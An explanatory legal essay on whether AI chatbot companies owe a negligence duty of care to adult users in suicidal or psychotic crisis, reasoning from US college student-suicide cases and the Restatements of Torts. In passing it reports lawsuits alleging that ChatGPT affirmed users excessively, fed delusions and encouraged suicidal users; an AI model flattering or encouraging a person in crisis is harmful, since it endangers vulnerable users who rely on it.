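# The Duty of Care AI Developers Owe Adult Users in Acute Distress

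## When the law requires one person to protect another

A duty of care is a legal obligation to act with reasonable care toward someone else. Without one, a negligence lawsuit fails. Since 2025, American courts have had to consider whether the companies that run AI chatbots owe this duty to adult users in acute distress, meaning people at near-term risk of serious harm from a suicidal crisis, mania or psychosis.

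Suppose that an adult, alone at home, tells a chatbot that they plan to end their life. Nobody else knows, and the company's software will answer within seconds. What does the law require the company to do, and why? Cases like this have already reached the courts. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026), a study of how chatbots affirm their users, lists suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the suicides of adults aged 23, 26 and 48.

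A passer-by, a nurse and a jailer who heard the same words from a person in acute distress would not all have the same legal duty to that person, and the passer-by would usually have none. The differences come from tort law, under which a person who harms another may have to pay damages. Most of it is state law that judges have built up case by case. As of 2025, US courts had mostly not settled whether a developer is liable for what its chatbot says, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), so for now most of the guidance comes from cases about people and institutions.

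### The stranger on the pier

A negligence claim has four elements, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), a suit over a graduate student's suicide. The person suing has to show that the other side had a duty to take reasonable care toward them, that it breached this duty, that they suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. The family of the person in the opening scene would have to prove all four. The parties would argue over what the company did with the message (breach) and whether anything else it could have done would have made a difference (causation).

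A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty. According to a New Hampshire opinion in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a chapter of a torts casebook, a jury may consider breach only after the court has found a duty and set the standard of care. A finding of no duty therefore ends the case, however badly the defendant behaved. Berkeley law professor Stephen Sugarman's *Misusing the "No Duty" Doctrine in Tort Decisions* (2016) illustrates this with a law student reading at the end of a pier. A stranger falls into the water and cries out. The student could toss a life ring with almost no effort but does nothing, and the stranger drowns. Even if a jury would find that the student acted unreasonably, the stranger's family recovers nothing from her.

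The Massachusetts justices applied this no-rescue rule to suicide and concluded that, in general, nobody has a duty to prevent another person's suicide. They quoted a standard treatise on the law's refusal to impose on strangers "the moral obligation of common humanity." Sugarman notes that scholars dispute every justification for the rule, but American courts follow it.

Courts still generally hold that a person has no duty to protect another from a danger they did not help create, unless a special relationship imposes one. In *Burke v. Wilson* (2025), the Vermont Superior Court rejected a claim that a mother was liable for a man's death because she had not disclosed her son's past dangerous behavior or the presence of firearms. The complaint alleged that she had failed to warn or protect the victim, but not that she had contributed to the danger. California, where families have filed several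 of the chatbot suits, has the same rule. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued the United States Olympic Committee. The state's Supreme Court upheld the committee's dismissal from the suit because the athletes had not adequately alleged a special relationship that would oblige it to protect them.

### Three ways around the rule

The no-rescue rule has three main exceptions: the defendant created the risk, had a special relationship with the victim, or undertook to protect them. Courts often look for these exceptions in the Restatements of Torts, summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement (Second) dates from 1965 and the relevant part of the Restatement (Third) from 2012. Neither binds a court, and Delaware's Supreme Court declined in 2009 to adopt any section of the newer one.

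In the simplest case, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. CALI's casebook chapter *Negligence* takes this rule from section 6 of the Restatement (Third). The duty can continue after the act is over. Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, give the example of a driver who collides with another car and, even if not at fault, must take reasonable care to prevent further harm to the other driver.

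For a chatbot, a lot depends on how one describes the replies. If the software encouraged a suicidal user, or fed a delusion for weeks, the family can say that the company made the danger worse. If it gave a bland answer to someone already in crisis, the company can say that it merely failed to help. The two descriptions can fit a single defendant. In the case that became the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Cotten v. Wilson* (2019), a woman died by suicide while staying alone in the house of her former partner, a psychiatrist. Her estate alleged that he had left something dangerous where she could reach it, and that he had not made sure she kept up her treatment after an earlier suicide attempt. The state's Court of Appeals treated the first allegation as a harmful act, for which the estate needed no special relationship. It rejected the second as a mere failure to act. (The estate lost in the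 end, on causation.)

A special relationship is one in which the law requires one party to take positive steps to protect the other. Section 314A of the Restatement (Second) covers carriers and their passengers, innkeepers and their guests, businesses open to the public and their visitors, and custodians and the people in their custody. Section 40 of the Restatement (Third) keeps those and adds, among others, schools with their students and landlords with their tenants. The duty is to use reasonable care, and it covers only risks that arise within the scope of the relationship.

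Sugarman discusses Mary Ann Verdugo, who had a cardiac arrest while shopping at a Target store in California. The other customers had no legal duty to help her, but the store's employees had to summon help. Someone called an ambulance, but it came too late, and her family argued that Target should have kept a defibrillator on hand. In 2014 the California Supreme Court held that Target had no duty to do so. Sugarman thinks the court confused duty with breach. On this view, Target plainly owed its customer a duty of care, and a jury should have decided whether it breached that duty by not having a defibrillator. The same dispute could easily arise over chatbots. A judge might accept that a company has a special relationship with its users and still refuse to require a particular safeguard, such as human review of alarming conversations.

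Chatbot companies are not on either list. The section 40 list is open-ended, though, and its drafters named family members as a likely addition, so a plaintiff may ask a court to extend it. Even a defendant on the list is not liable, under the comments to section 314A, if it neither knows nor should know of the danger.

The last exception to the rule is an undertaking, a protective task that someone takes on voluntarily and must then perform with reasonable care. Schwartz and Appel's example is a neighbor who agrees to look after a pet and then neglects it. Under section 42 of the Restatement (Third), the duty applies when the person providing a service knows or should know that it will reduce a risk of harm. That person is liable only if their carelessness increased the risk or the other person reasonably relied on their help.

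The claim in *Nguyen* failed because the court found no evidence that the student relied on MIT's services or that they increased his risk. MIT offered counseling and student support, but he had used them only briefly, nearly two years before he died, and had turned to clinicians elsewhere. A chatbot company that advertises crisis detection might face a stronger claim from a user who counted on it. A user who had never heard of the feature would have trouble proving reliance, and would have to show instead that the feature made things worse. Schwartz and Appel, who write from the defense side, object that section 42 is too broad because it covers promises and contracts, and services for a whole class of people as well as for a named individual.

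Under section 38 of the Restatement (Third), a court deciding whether a tort duty exists may rely on a statute that requires someone to protect others. In the drafters' example, a landlord ignores requests to fix a broken lock in a town whose ordinance requires working locks but does not mention lawsuits. Schwartz and Appel call this the most dramatic change in the chapter and complain that it gives judges almost no standard for choosing which statutes count. California and New York now have laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with the user. Section 38 gives plaintiffs a reason to cite these laws even where they do not spell out a right to sue.

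### Why suicide used to end the case

In older cases, plaintiffs usually lost on causation even when they proved a duty. Courts treated suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability even if the death would not have happened without the earlier wrong.

*Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California Court of Appeal decision, traces the history of the idea. English common law made suicide a felony, and the Crown took the dead person's goods. The judges thought this view was an unstated basis for the early American rulings. Since suicide had never been a crime in California, they felt free to reconsider. The Tennessee Supreme Court reasons instead that no reasonable person could foresee a rational person choosing to die.

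That reasoning led to terrible results. In a Tennessee case from 1965, a man subjected a woman to prolonged and sadistic violence. She attempted suicide, then told a friend that she meant to end her life. The friend asked the man to take her to a hospital and not to leave her alone. He left, and she died by suicide. The court ruled for him because she had been lucid when she acted. In 2019 the Tennessee Supreme Court found it hard to imagine the same outcome today.

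In *McLaughlin v. Sullivan* (1983), the New Hampshire Supreme Court stated the two exceptions that had developed. A defendant may be liable for actually causing the suicide, or for failing in a duty to prevent it.

The causing exception began with delirium. Under section 455 of the original Restatement, a person whose negligence brings on another's delirium or insanity is liable for what the victim then does to themselves, if the victim cannot understand the act or cannot resist the impulse. The *Tate* court made the test somewhat easier to meet. It did not matter, the judges wrote, that the person "knew what he was doing," so long as a mental illness that the defendant caused had produced an uncontrollable impulse. (Where the defendant meant to inflict serious distress, they did not require even that. It was enough that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.)

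States differ on this exception. For people not in custody, Massachusetts limits it to impulses that follow a physical injury, which a conversation cannot inflict. In California, words may be enough, because *Tate* involved threats and accusations. The difference matters in current chatbot litigation. Ayanian reports in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness as well as his death.

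The failure-to-prevent exception started with jails and hospitals. A jailer who knows that a prisoner is suicidal must guard against suicide, so it would make little sense to let the suicide excuse the jailer. Courts extended the exception to other special relationships, usually medical ones. A plaintiff who can establish a special relationship therefore gets past both the no-rescue rule and the rule about superseding causes.

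Tennessee courts have since moved away from fixed exceptions and toward asking whether the suicide was a reasonably foreseeable probability. In 2017 the state's Court of Appeals let a mother's suit go forward. She had repeatedly called emergency services to report that her daughter was threatening suicide, and the dispatchers had allegedly refused to send anyone. In *Cotten* the estate lost on the same question. The woman had attempted suicide ten months earlier, but the court found too little evidence that her former partner could have foreseen another attempt that weekend. One justice dissented.

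The user in the opening scene has stated a plan, which removes most of the doubt about foreseeability. The family would still have to show that the company's conduct caused the death, which in California means showing that the conduct was a substantial factor in the death. Ayanian expects the negligence claims in the current suits to depend on causation and the facts of each case.

### The company that runs the chatbot

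The developer and the provider of a chatbot may be different companies. The developer trains the underlying model, and the provider runs the chatbot that a person talks to. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. A small firm that builds a companion app on someone else's model is only a provider.

The provider deals directly with the user. It writes the instructions that shape the chatbot's manner, decides what happens when a message mentions suicide, and can stop a conversation. Claims about special relationships and undertakings fit the provider much better than they fit a developer that only supplies a model. A developer that releases a model for others to download and run never receives the user's message. Developers that host the model for another company's app fall in between, because they process the message without dealing with the person who wrote it.

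A developer could still owe users a duty. If it trained the model carelessly, a plaintiff can argue that it created the risk. Under section 43 of the Restatement (Third), someone who provides a service to one party can also owe a duty to another. Schwartz and Appel give the example of a community group that offers to clear the ice in front of a shop and then forgets, so that a pedestrian slips. A developer that promised a provider it would handle suicidal messages would be in a similar position toward the provider's users.

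Plaintiffs usually plead product liability as well, which requires no special relationship. A company that sells a defective product can be liable to people the product injures simply for selling it. But courts have typically treated software as a service, so a chatbot may not count as a product.

### Why colleges are the closest comparison

Jails and hospitals are poor models for a chatbot company. They hold people in custody or under professional care, and that control gives them most of their power to prevent a suicide. Schools act partly in place of children's parents. A chatbot provider cannot confine or examine anyone, and an adult user can end the conversation at any time.

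Colleges are similar in these respects. Their students are mostly adults who come and go as they please and have a right to keep their medical lives private. Yet the college teaches them, often houses them, runs their sports and offers them counseling. The Massachusetts justices wrote that universities are "clearly not bystanders or strangers" to their students, but also that they are not responsible for monitoring every part of students' lives. They therefore recognized a narrow duty, which arises only when the university actually knows of a recent suicide attempt or of a stated plan or intention to attempt suicide. *Student Suicide On-Campus* (Nadarajah, 2021) found that Canadian courts had recognized a duty to prevent suicide for jailers, hospitals and schoolteachers but not for universities.

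The comparison with colleges is imperfect. A college knows its students' names, usually has an emergency contact on file, and can send someone to knock on a door, while a chatbot provider may have only an email address. But a college learns of a student's plan only if someone on its staff hears of it, whereas the provider's software receives the user's words directly and is about to reply.

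## How courts stopped treating colleges as parents

For most of the history of American higher education, students who sued their colleges could expect to lose. Judges compared colleges to parents, who had wide power over their children and were largely protected from their lawsuits. Courts abandoned that comparison in the 1960s and had to decide what colleges owed adult students. Some decided that colleges owed them almost nothing, while others found a limited duty. Later cases about student suicide draw on both lines of decisions.

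### A power without a duty

The old doctrine was called in loco parentis, "in the place of a parent." One of its best-known statements comes from a case brought by a restaurant owner, J. S. Gott. In September 1911 he had just taken over a restaurant across the street from Berea College in Kentucky when the college announced that it would immediately dismiss any student who entered an eating house it did not control. Berea expelled two or three students within days, and the others stayed away. Gott sued for an injunction and damages, and also claimed that college officers had called him a bootlegger at chapel.

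In *Gott v. Berea College* (1913), a restaurant owner challenged a college rule against students eating at outside restaurants, and lost. Judge Nunn wrote that college authorities "stand in loco parentis concerning the physical and moral welfare" of their pupils and may make any rule for them that a parent could make. Courts would interfere only if a rule was unlawful or against public policy. Nunn thought this rule quite reasonable, partly because students might bring an epidemic back from a dirty restaurant. Even if it had been unreasonable, Gott could not complain of it because he was an outsider.

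Other colleges used the same power more freely. Peter Lake (1999) gives examples in *The Rise of Duty and the Fall of In Loco Parentis*. Syracuse University successfully expelled a woman for not being "a typical Syracuse girl." Stetson University won a case in 1924 after expelling a student for "offensive habits."

In loco parentis gave colleges a parent's power over students but no duty to keep them safe. Lake, following an earlier scholar, says that no court in that period ever relied on the doctrine to hold a college responsible for protecting a student. Parents were almost immune from suits by their children, and colleges had the same immunity when they disciplined students.

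Students who sued over physical injuries faced other barriers. Private colleges could claim immunity as charities, and public colleges could claim the state's immunity. In 1925 a student injured in a laboratory accident at Cornell lost a jury award because the court regarded the university as a charity. Even when a college had no immunity, a student who was partly to blame for an accident could recover nothing in most states.

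Courts first limited colleges' parental power to discipline students. In 1960, students at Alabama State College for Negroes in Montgomery held a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter. According to Quimbee's summary of *Dixon v. Alabama State Board of Education*, the governor suggested that the college president expel them. After further demonstrations, the state board sent expulsion notices to nine students without a hearing, and six of them sued. In 1961 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the South, ruled that a public college must give students notice and some opportunity for a hearing before expelling them for misconduct.

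Lake treats *Dixon* as the start of the decline of in loco parentis. Later courts protected speech, association and privacy on public campuses. The Constitution does not bind private colleges in this way, but judges began to read their contracts with students more generously.

*Dixon* limited a college's power over its students, but tort law determined whether the college owed them a duty of care. Separate changes in tort law made it easier for injured students to sue. Through the 1960s and 1970s, most states cut back the immunities of charities and governments. They also adopted comparative fault, under which a jury divides the blame in percentages and a partly careless plaintiff can still recover something. By the late 1970s, an injured student's lawsuit could usually proceed far enough to argue about whether the college owed a duty.

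### The college as bystander

The leading case arose from an annual off-campus picnic held by the sophomore class at Delaware Valley College in Pennsylvania. *Shared Responsibility* (Butler, 2003), an article on what law schools owe students they send on work placements, describes the case in detail. Most of the class was under the state's drinking age. The class president, also underage, bought about seven half-kegs of beer with a check that a faculty adviser had co-signed, and the college's duplicating center printed flyers decorated with beer mugs. The adviser did not attend or send anyone else, and the college provided no transport. A student named Bradshaw got a ride home with a drunk classmate, Rawlings, who lost control of the car. The crash left Bradshaw quadriplegic.

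The trial judge thought that the college had helped create the danger and therefore owed ordinary care even without a special relationship, and a jury found it liable. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, reversed in *Bradshaw v. Rawlings* (1979), predicting how Pennsylvania's own courts would rule.

Judge Aldisert's opinion starts from the end of in loco parentis. Students had fought for the right to run their own lives, and colleges no longer controlled their morals. Schools had a special relationship with children because children were in their custody, but college students were adults who could protect their own interests. Bradshaw could not rely on the college's ban on alcohol either, because the ban mostly repeated state law and adopting it had not taken students into the college's custody. Judge Aldisert also remarked that many of these students came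 from New Jersey, where the drinking age was 18, and that the judges themselves could attest that "beer drinking by college students is a common experience." Imposing a duty in such circumstances would put "an impossible burden" on the college.

Butler objects that the right to vote does not give an 18-year-old mature judgment, that a duty to take reasonable care is not a duty to guarantee safety, and that the college had not merely stood by. The last objection seems the most damaging, because a college that helps pay for the beer and prints the invitations has helped create the risk. The burden was not impossible either. Butler points out that the adviser could have asked what the check was for, or that the college could have sent a van. A jury could have decided the causation question of whether a van would have kept Bradshaw out of Rawlings's car.

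Still, the judges had some reason to worry that a college held liable for its students' drinking might well go back to searching their rooms. That is a good argument for a narrow duty, but a weaker one for no duty.

Other courts found *Bradshaw* persuasive. In *Baldwin v. Zoradi* (1981), a California appellate court ruled against a student whose driver had got drunk in a university dormitory and then raced other students. The judges wrote that "only by giving them responsibilities can students grow into responsible adulthood." Butler notes that the judges had earlier refused to impose a duty because, they said, college students were already adults.

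*Beach v. University of Utah* (1986) involved Danna Beach, a 20-year-old student on a required weekend field trip with her biology class. After the day's work the class went to a rancher's lamb roast, where she and her professor both drank alcohol. She drank whiskey in the back of the university van on the way back to camp, lost her way in the dark while walking to her tent, and fell from a cliff. She too became quadriplegic.

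Beach's lawyer conceded that a teacher does not owe a student protection merely because they are teacher and student. Beach argued instead that the professor should have kept an eye on her because, on an earlier trip, he had found her asleep in the bushes after she drank some wine. Justice Zimmerman rejected this on the facts. Beach had told the professor that the first incident was unusual, nothing similar had happened since, and by her own account she seemed sober when she left the van. The opinion therefore leaves some room for a duty based on knowledge of one student's particular vulnerability, the issue that later decided *Nguyen*.

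Justice Zimmerman then reasoned more broadly, noting that Beach could vote, sign contracts and stand trial as an adult, and that an employee who got drunk on a business trip could not realistically blame the employer. He wrote that courts should be reluctant to call a relationship special if nobody could perform the resulting duty, or if the duty would conflict with the relationship itself. A duty to supervise every student's drinking failed on both grounds, because a university would have to "babysit each student" and the campus would become repressive.

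Respect for student freedom explains much less about *Rabel v. Illinois Wesleyan University* (1987), because Cherie Rabel had not chosen the risk. A fraternity was holding a long, drunken daytime party. One of its members called her to the lobby of her dormitory, threw her over his shoulder and ran outside through a gauntlet of fraternity brothers. He fell, and she suffered permanent head injuries.

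Rabel argued that the university had marketed itself as a religious school that supervised its students and enforced a ban on alcohol, and that she had paid high tuition for that reason. The Illinois appellate court upheld the dismissal of her claim against the university. She could not name any court that had treated a college's rules or handbook as a commitment to provide a safe environment, and the judges repeated that a college does not insure its students' safety. Butler thinks the judges missed how her case differed from Bradshaw's. Rabel argued that she had relied on the rule against drinking when she chose the college, which comes much closer to an undertaking than Bradshaw's argument that a college with such a rule must enforce it.

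These rulings may also have made campuses more dangerous by discouraging colleges from helping students. Butler, drawing on Lake's work with Robert Bickel, writes that administrators came to believe that taking any step to protect students would give them duties they did not otherwise have.

### How a limited duty came back

Massachusetts had accepted an argument from reliance four years before *Rabel*, in a case about campus security rather than a handbook. An intruder abducted Lisa Mullins, a freshman, from her dormitory at Pine Manor College and raped her. In *Mullins v. Pine Manor College* (1983), the state's Supreme Judicial Court held on two grounds, one of them reliance, that the college had a duty to take reasonable care to protect her from such attacks.

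The judges based the college's duty partly on custom. An expert for Mullins had visited 18 colleges in the area and found that all of them took steps to provide adequate security. The judges took this as evidence of a general agreement that colleges should protect resident students from crime. The duty also made practical sense, since the college was much better placed than a student to provide guards and locks, and some freshmen had never lived in a residence hall or a city before.

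The other ground was that the college had undertaken to protect its students. Pine Manor charged tuition and a dormitory fee, required freshmen to live on campus, and had a fence and guards that visiting families would notice. Students and their parents relied on that protection. The judges acknowledged that in loco parentis was in decline, but wrote that a college's freedom from policing its students' morals "does not entitle it to abandon any effort to ensure their physical safety."

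Lake argues that courts could issue *Bradshaw* and *Mullins* within four years of each other because judges in both kinds of case were starting to treat colleges like businesses. Landlords had to guard against foreseeable intruders, so colleges with dormitories did too. But American law at the time held almost nobody except bars responsible for an adult's drinking, and colleges benefited from that as well. In Lake's view, *Bradshaw* and the cases that followed it amounted to an immunity for alcohol-related injuries.

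Suicide has features of both cases. The danger comes from the student's own act, as it did in *Beach*, and a fence can't keep it out. But someone at the college may see the danger clearly, and a student in acute distress may be even less able to guard against it than Mullins was against an intruder.

Butler calls *Furek v. University of Delaware* (1991) a turning point. During a fraternity's "Hell Night," a member poured a caustic oven cleaner over Jeffrey Furek, a student on a football scholarship, and scarred him permanently. The jury put 93 percent of the blame on the university and 7 percent on the student who poured it. The trial judge set aside the verdict against the university, ruling that it owed Furek no duty.

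The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. The university had repeatedly warned fraternities that it would punish hazing, and its staff knew that hazing went on. The judges reasoned that by adopting this policy and providing campus security, the university had taken on a duty to carry them out with reasonable care. They also applied the rule that a landowner must protect people it has invited onto its property from foreseeable dangerous acts by others. They agreed with *Bradshaw* that a university need not guarantee its students' safety or police their morals, but they did not think this ruled out a duty of care. They found the jury's division of blame out of proportion and ordered a new trial on that issue alone.

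Courts in other states reached similar results while still refusing to find a "special relationship" between a college and its students. In *Nero v. Kansas State University* (1993), the university had housed a man in a coed dormitory although it knew that another student had accused him of rape, and he then raped Shana Nero there. The court held that the university, like any landlord, owed its tenant reasonable care to protect her from crimes it could foresee and control.

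### Bickel and Lake's facilitator

Bickel, who also taught law at Stetson, and Lake drew on this history to develop a theory of what a college should be. In *The Rights and Responsibilities of the Modern University* (1999), they named the bystander era and called a college that has found the right balance a facilitator. Lake's article of the same year divides the history into four phases. Immunity lasted until the early 1960s, and the civil rights rulings followed. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, colleges were bystanders for some purposes and businesses for others. Since then, courts have increasingly asked what reasonable care requires.

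A college that acts as a facilitator shares responsibility for safety with its students. It tells them about risks it understands better than they do, offers support, and takes reasonable precautions. The students make their own decisions and are responsible for how they use the information and help. At Delaware Valley, a facilitator would have refused to pay for minors' beer and might have provided transport. A jury could still have put most of the blame on Rawlings for driving and some on Bradshaw for getting into the car.

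| | Parent (in loco parentis) | Bystander | Facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The college, which may regulate nearly all of a student's life | The student, as an adult | The student, with information and some limits from the college |
| Who bears the risk | The student, because immunities block most suits | The student, or whoever directly caused the injury | Both, according to their share of the fault |
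| What the institution must do | Very little that a court will enforce | Avoid creating dangers and keep its premises safe | Take reasonable care to inform, support and protect |

A college acting as a facilitator lacks a parent's control over the student but, unlike a bystander, must act before an injury happens. Courts can apply this idea without new law because comparative fault already lets juries divide responsibility.

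Courts have nevertheless adopted the spirit of the model more than the model itself. All the rulings described so far, from *Gott* to *Nero*, came before the book. Butler, who wanted judges to apply the model to law students on placements, found in 2003 that they were still relying on exceptions to the no-duty rule and comparisons with business. In a Florida case from 2000, a doctoral student in psychology was abducted and raped after leaving her required placement at an outside agency, and the state's Supreme Court held that her university owed her a duty of care. That result fits the facilitator model, under which a university would at least warn an adult student about a dangerous site, but the court reached it through ordinary negligence principles.

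Later courts have moved toward the same middle ground by another route. The State University of New York's *Mental Health Issues* (2020) describes courts as recognizing a limited special relationship that balances in loco parentis and the bystander approach. A 2018 column in *College Planning & Management* discussed that year's rulings by the California and Massachusetts high courts under the heading of shared responsibility, but the duty in those rulings rests on a special relationship, which has its own conditions and limits.

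The model leaves many questions open when used to decide cases. If a student tells a resident adviser that they have been thinking about suicide, "shared responsibility" does not settle whether the adviser must tell anyone, whether the college may call the student's parents over the student's objection, or whether it matters if the student has a plan. The model also depends on students being able to weigh information and act on it, which a person in a suicidal crisis or a psychotic episode may be unable to do.

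Lake's article responds to some of these doubts. Many college lawyers feared that any duty would bring back in loco parentis. Lake calls that fear "historically misguided and doctrinally incoherent," because the old doctrine protected colleges from suits. A college that owes a duty can also still win in court. In *Mintz v. New York* (1975), students drowned on an outing club's overnight canoe trip. The court held that the university owed them reasonable care but ruled in its favor, because the trip was well prepared and a sudden, unforeseeable wind had tipped the canoes. As for vagueness, Lake says that courts must judge each college by its own circumstances, since universities resemble businesses but are not the same as shopping malls or restaurants.

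The historical reply is convincing, and *Mintz* shows that a duty can be quite modest, but the answer on vagueness is less satisfying. Judges deciding whether to recognize a new duty often weigh policy factors, including how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant was, and how heavy a burden the duty would impose. Bickel and Lake's book also sets out these factors. The California judges in *Baldwin* weighed factors of this kind in 1981 and concluded that the university owed the student no duty of care. Sixteen years after the book, Ramos (2015) still described the outcomes of suits over violent or self-injurious students as "wildly inconsistent."

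More recently, judges have looked to a college's actual control for a firmer limit on its duty. *University's Duty to Protect Students*, a commentary on a sexual assault case against Washington State University, reports that the court limited the university's duty to the campus and school-related activities because a university cannot control where students go off campus. The dissenting justices would have extended the duty beyond the campus.

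## The first rulings on students known to be suicidal, 2000 to 2005

Between 2000 and 2005, judges in four states considered lawsuits over students who died by suicide after a college employee learned they were in danger. The families wanted to hold deans and dormitory staff with no clinical training liable, as well as counselors and psychiatrists, who already owe duties to their patients. Two courts ruled that the nonclinical employees had no duty to the student, and two let the claims go forward.

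### Iowa: no duty to call the parents

Sanjay Jain had just turned 18 when he entered the University of Iowa in 1994. He was soon skipping classes and was on disciplinary probation for smoking marijuana, but he told his parents that college was "awesome." Early on November 20, resident assistants in his dormitory found him arguing with his girlfriend outside his rooms. She told them that he was preparing to kill himself and had the means in his room, and he confirmed this when they spoke to him separately. After talking with them for about an hour, he promised to seek counseling once he had slept.

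The next day Beth Merritt, the hall coordinator, met with Jain, who would neither admit nor deny that he had attempted suicide. She urged him to get counseling, gave him her home phone number, and told him to remove the item from his room because university rules prohibited it. She asked to call his parents, and he refused. Her supervisor agreed with her approach and did nothing more. The university had an unwritten policy of contacting parents when there was evidence of a suicide attempt, but only the dean of students could decide to contact them, and nobody told the dean. Jain went home for Thanksgiving without telling his family what had happened. He died in his room on December 4, two weeks after the argument, having brought back the item that Merritt had told him to remove.

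These facts come from *Jain v. State* (2000), in which the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld summary judgment for the university. Summary judgment ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. By then Jain's father had narrowed the suit to the failure to notify the parents, and he conceded that a university does not have custody of its students. He mainly argued that the staff had begun to help his son (an "undertaking" in law) and so had to follow through by telling the dean.

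The justices applied the older Restatement's rule on undertakings strictly. They reasoned that a careless helper increases the risk only by leaving the person worse off than if nobody had offered help, and that reliance means giving up some other source of help because of what the defendant did or promised. Jain had not followed up on the counseling he was urged to seek, and nobody had kept him from getting help elsewhere. The justices contrasted his case with a botched rescue at sea, in which mistaken reports of a ship's position had led other searchers to give up. They also held that, without a special relationship, the suicide was a superseding cause.

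### Virginia and Massachusetts: claims that could proceed

A federal judge in the Western District of Virginia took a different approach in *Schieszler v. Ferrum College* (2002). Ferrum had required Michael Frentzel, a freshman, to attend anger-management counseling before starting his second semester. Early that semester he had an argument with his girlfriend. *The Emerging Crisis of College Student Suicide* (Lake and Tribbensee, 2002) reports that campus police and his resident assistant responded and learned that he had sent his girlfriend a note saying he would kill himself. He wrote more notes, and staff found him in his room with self-inflicted bruises. The college had him sign a promise not to hurt himself and barred his girlfriend from his dormitory room. He died three days after the argument.

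Ferrum asked the court to dismiss the suit at the pleading stage, when a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Judge Jackson Kiser held that a special relationship between a college and a student could arise from the facts of a particular case, though he did not think a college has one with every student. He concluded that a jury could find "an imminent probability" that Frentzel would try to hurt himself, and that the defendants knew it. The parties settled before a jury heard the evidence. Massie (2008), in *Suicide on Campus*, reports that Ferrum admitted that "errors in judgment and communication by school personnel" were partly responsible for the death.

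*Is There a Duty?* (Dyer, 2008), a student note in the Michigan Law Review, reports that staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had known about Elizabeth Shin's troubles for more than a year. Shin spent a week in a psychiatric hospital in February 1999, during her first year. Nina Davis-Millis, a librarian and the housemaster of Shin's dormitory, told Shin's parents, with Shin's permission. In March 2000 Davis-Millis learned that Shin was injuring herself, persuaded her to get treatment on campus, and again told her parents with her consent. Davis-Millis stayed in touch with a dean about Shin and discouraged Shin from moving out of the dormitory.

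On April 8, campus police took Shin to the medical center after she threatened to kill herself. The psychiatrist on call judged that she was not acutely suicidal and released her. The next night, two students reported another threat. Davis-Millis called the psychiatrist and, on his instructions, checked on Shin. Deans and psychiatrists met the following morning and arranged for her to begin off-campus treatment the next day. On the night of the meeting, she suffered the injuries from which she later died.

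In June 2005 Judge Christine McEvoy, of the state's trial court, dismissed the claims against MIT. She let the claims against four psychiatrists and two administrators, Davis-Millis and the dean, go to a jury, as MIT Technology Review's *Wrongful-Death Suit Dismissed* (2005) reported. She wrote that the administrators "could reasonably foresee that Elizabeth would hurt herself without proper supervision," and concluded that they therefore had a special relationship with her. But McEvoy also denied the Shins summary judgment, and Massie reads the ruling as holding only that such a relationship could exist.

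No higher court resolved the ambiguity. MIT and the family settled in April 2006, four weeks before the trial date, for an undisclosed sum. Shin's father said the family had come to see her death as "likely a tragic accident." Gary Pavela, an authority on higher education law, predicted the ruling would now be cited rarely, if at all. Massie expected the legal questions to return, and they did in *Nguyen*, a later case in the same state.

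### Pennsylvania: the only jury verdict

Charles Mahoney, a junior at Allegheny College in Pennsylvania, had been depressed for several months and was seeing a counselor at the college. The University Times' *Suit over Allegheny College student's suicide exposes issues* (2006) reports that a psychiatrist evaluated him ten days before he died in 2002 and recommended neither involuntary hospitalization nor a call to his parents. In one of his last emails to the counselor, he wrote that he had no real friends at the college.

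In December 2005 a county trial court held that two of the college's deans had no duty to prevent Mahoney's suicide. Dyer reports that the judge reasoned much as the Iowa court had, finding that no employee had increased the risk and that Mahoney had not relied on their help to his detriment. The claims about his counseling remained. An Allegheny vice president told Inside Higher Ed that the suit had become "something closer to a medical malpractice case."

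Mahoney's was the only one of the four cases to reach a jury. In August 2006, after eight days of testimony and about three hours of deliberation, the jurors found the college and the counselor not liable. They also found Mahoney responsible for his own death. Inside Higher Ed reported that the college's insurer spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the defense.

### What separated the cases

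The danger was most obviously imminent in Virginia and Massachusetts. Frentzel kept writing notes during his last three days, and Shin's friends reported a new threat the night before her fatal injuries. Merritt last spoke to Jain after Thanksgiving, when he told her that things were going well. Still, Jain had admitted to the resident assistants that he was trying to kill himself, a warning at least as serious as a note. Imminence can explain why two judges thought the staff had to act at once, but not why the Iowa court found no duty of any kind.

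The way the lawyers argued the case is part of the answer. Jain's father claimed that the university's knowledge had created a special relationship, but he rested that claim mainly on the undertaking rule. Judge Kiser instead used the special relationship exception, which requires neither increased risk nor reliance. Lake and Tribbensee add that nobody in *Jain* seems to have argued that the university owed its student a duty as his landlord or under a contract.

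None of the colleges had custody of the student either. The promise Frentzel signed could not stop him from doing anything, though it looks like an attempt to control him. Lake and Tribbensee say that Kiser did not base the duty on the college's efforts to help. The promise mattered mainly as evidence that staff took the danger seriously. Barring his girlfriend from his room gave the college some control over his surroundings, and a lawyer relying on an undertaking might have argued that it left him more isolated. At MIT, Davis-Millis had encouraged Shin to stay in the dormitory and checked on her at night. By writing "without proper supervision", McEvoy assumed that the administrators could have supervised her, though neither could have made her accept supervision.

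Under the reliance part of the Iowa rule, a student who accepts a dean's promise of help and waits for it may have a claim, but one who refuses all help does not. Lake and Tribbensee object that the people most at risk, who deny that anything is wrong or isolate themselves, "will be owed the least amount of care in Iowa." If a chatbot user ignored a crisis line number on the screen, the provider would not be liable under Iowa's test for offering help carelessly, unless the offer had made the user's position worse.

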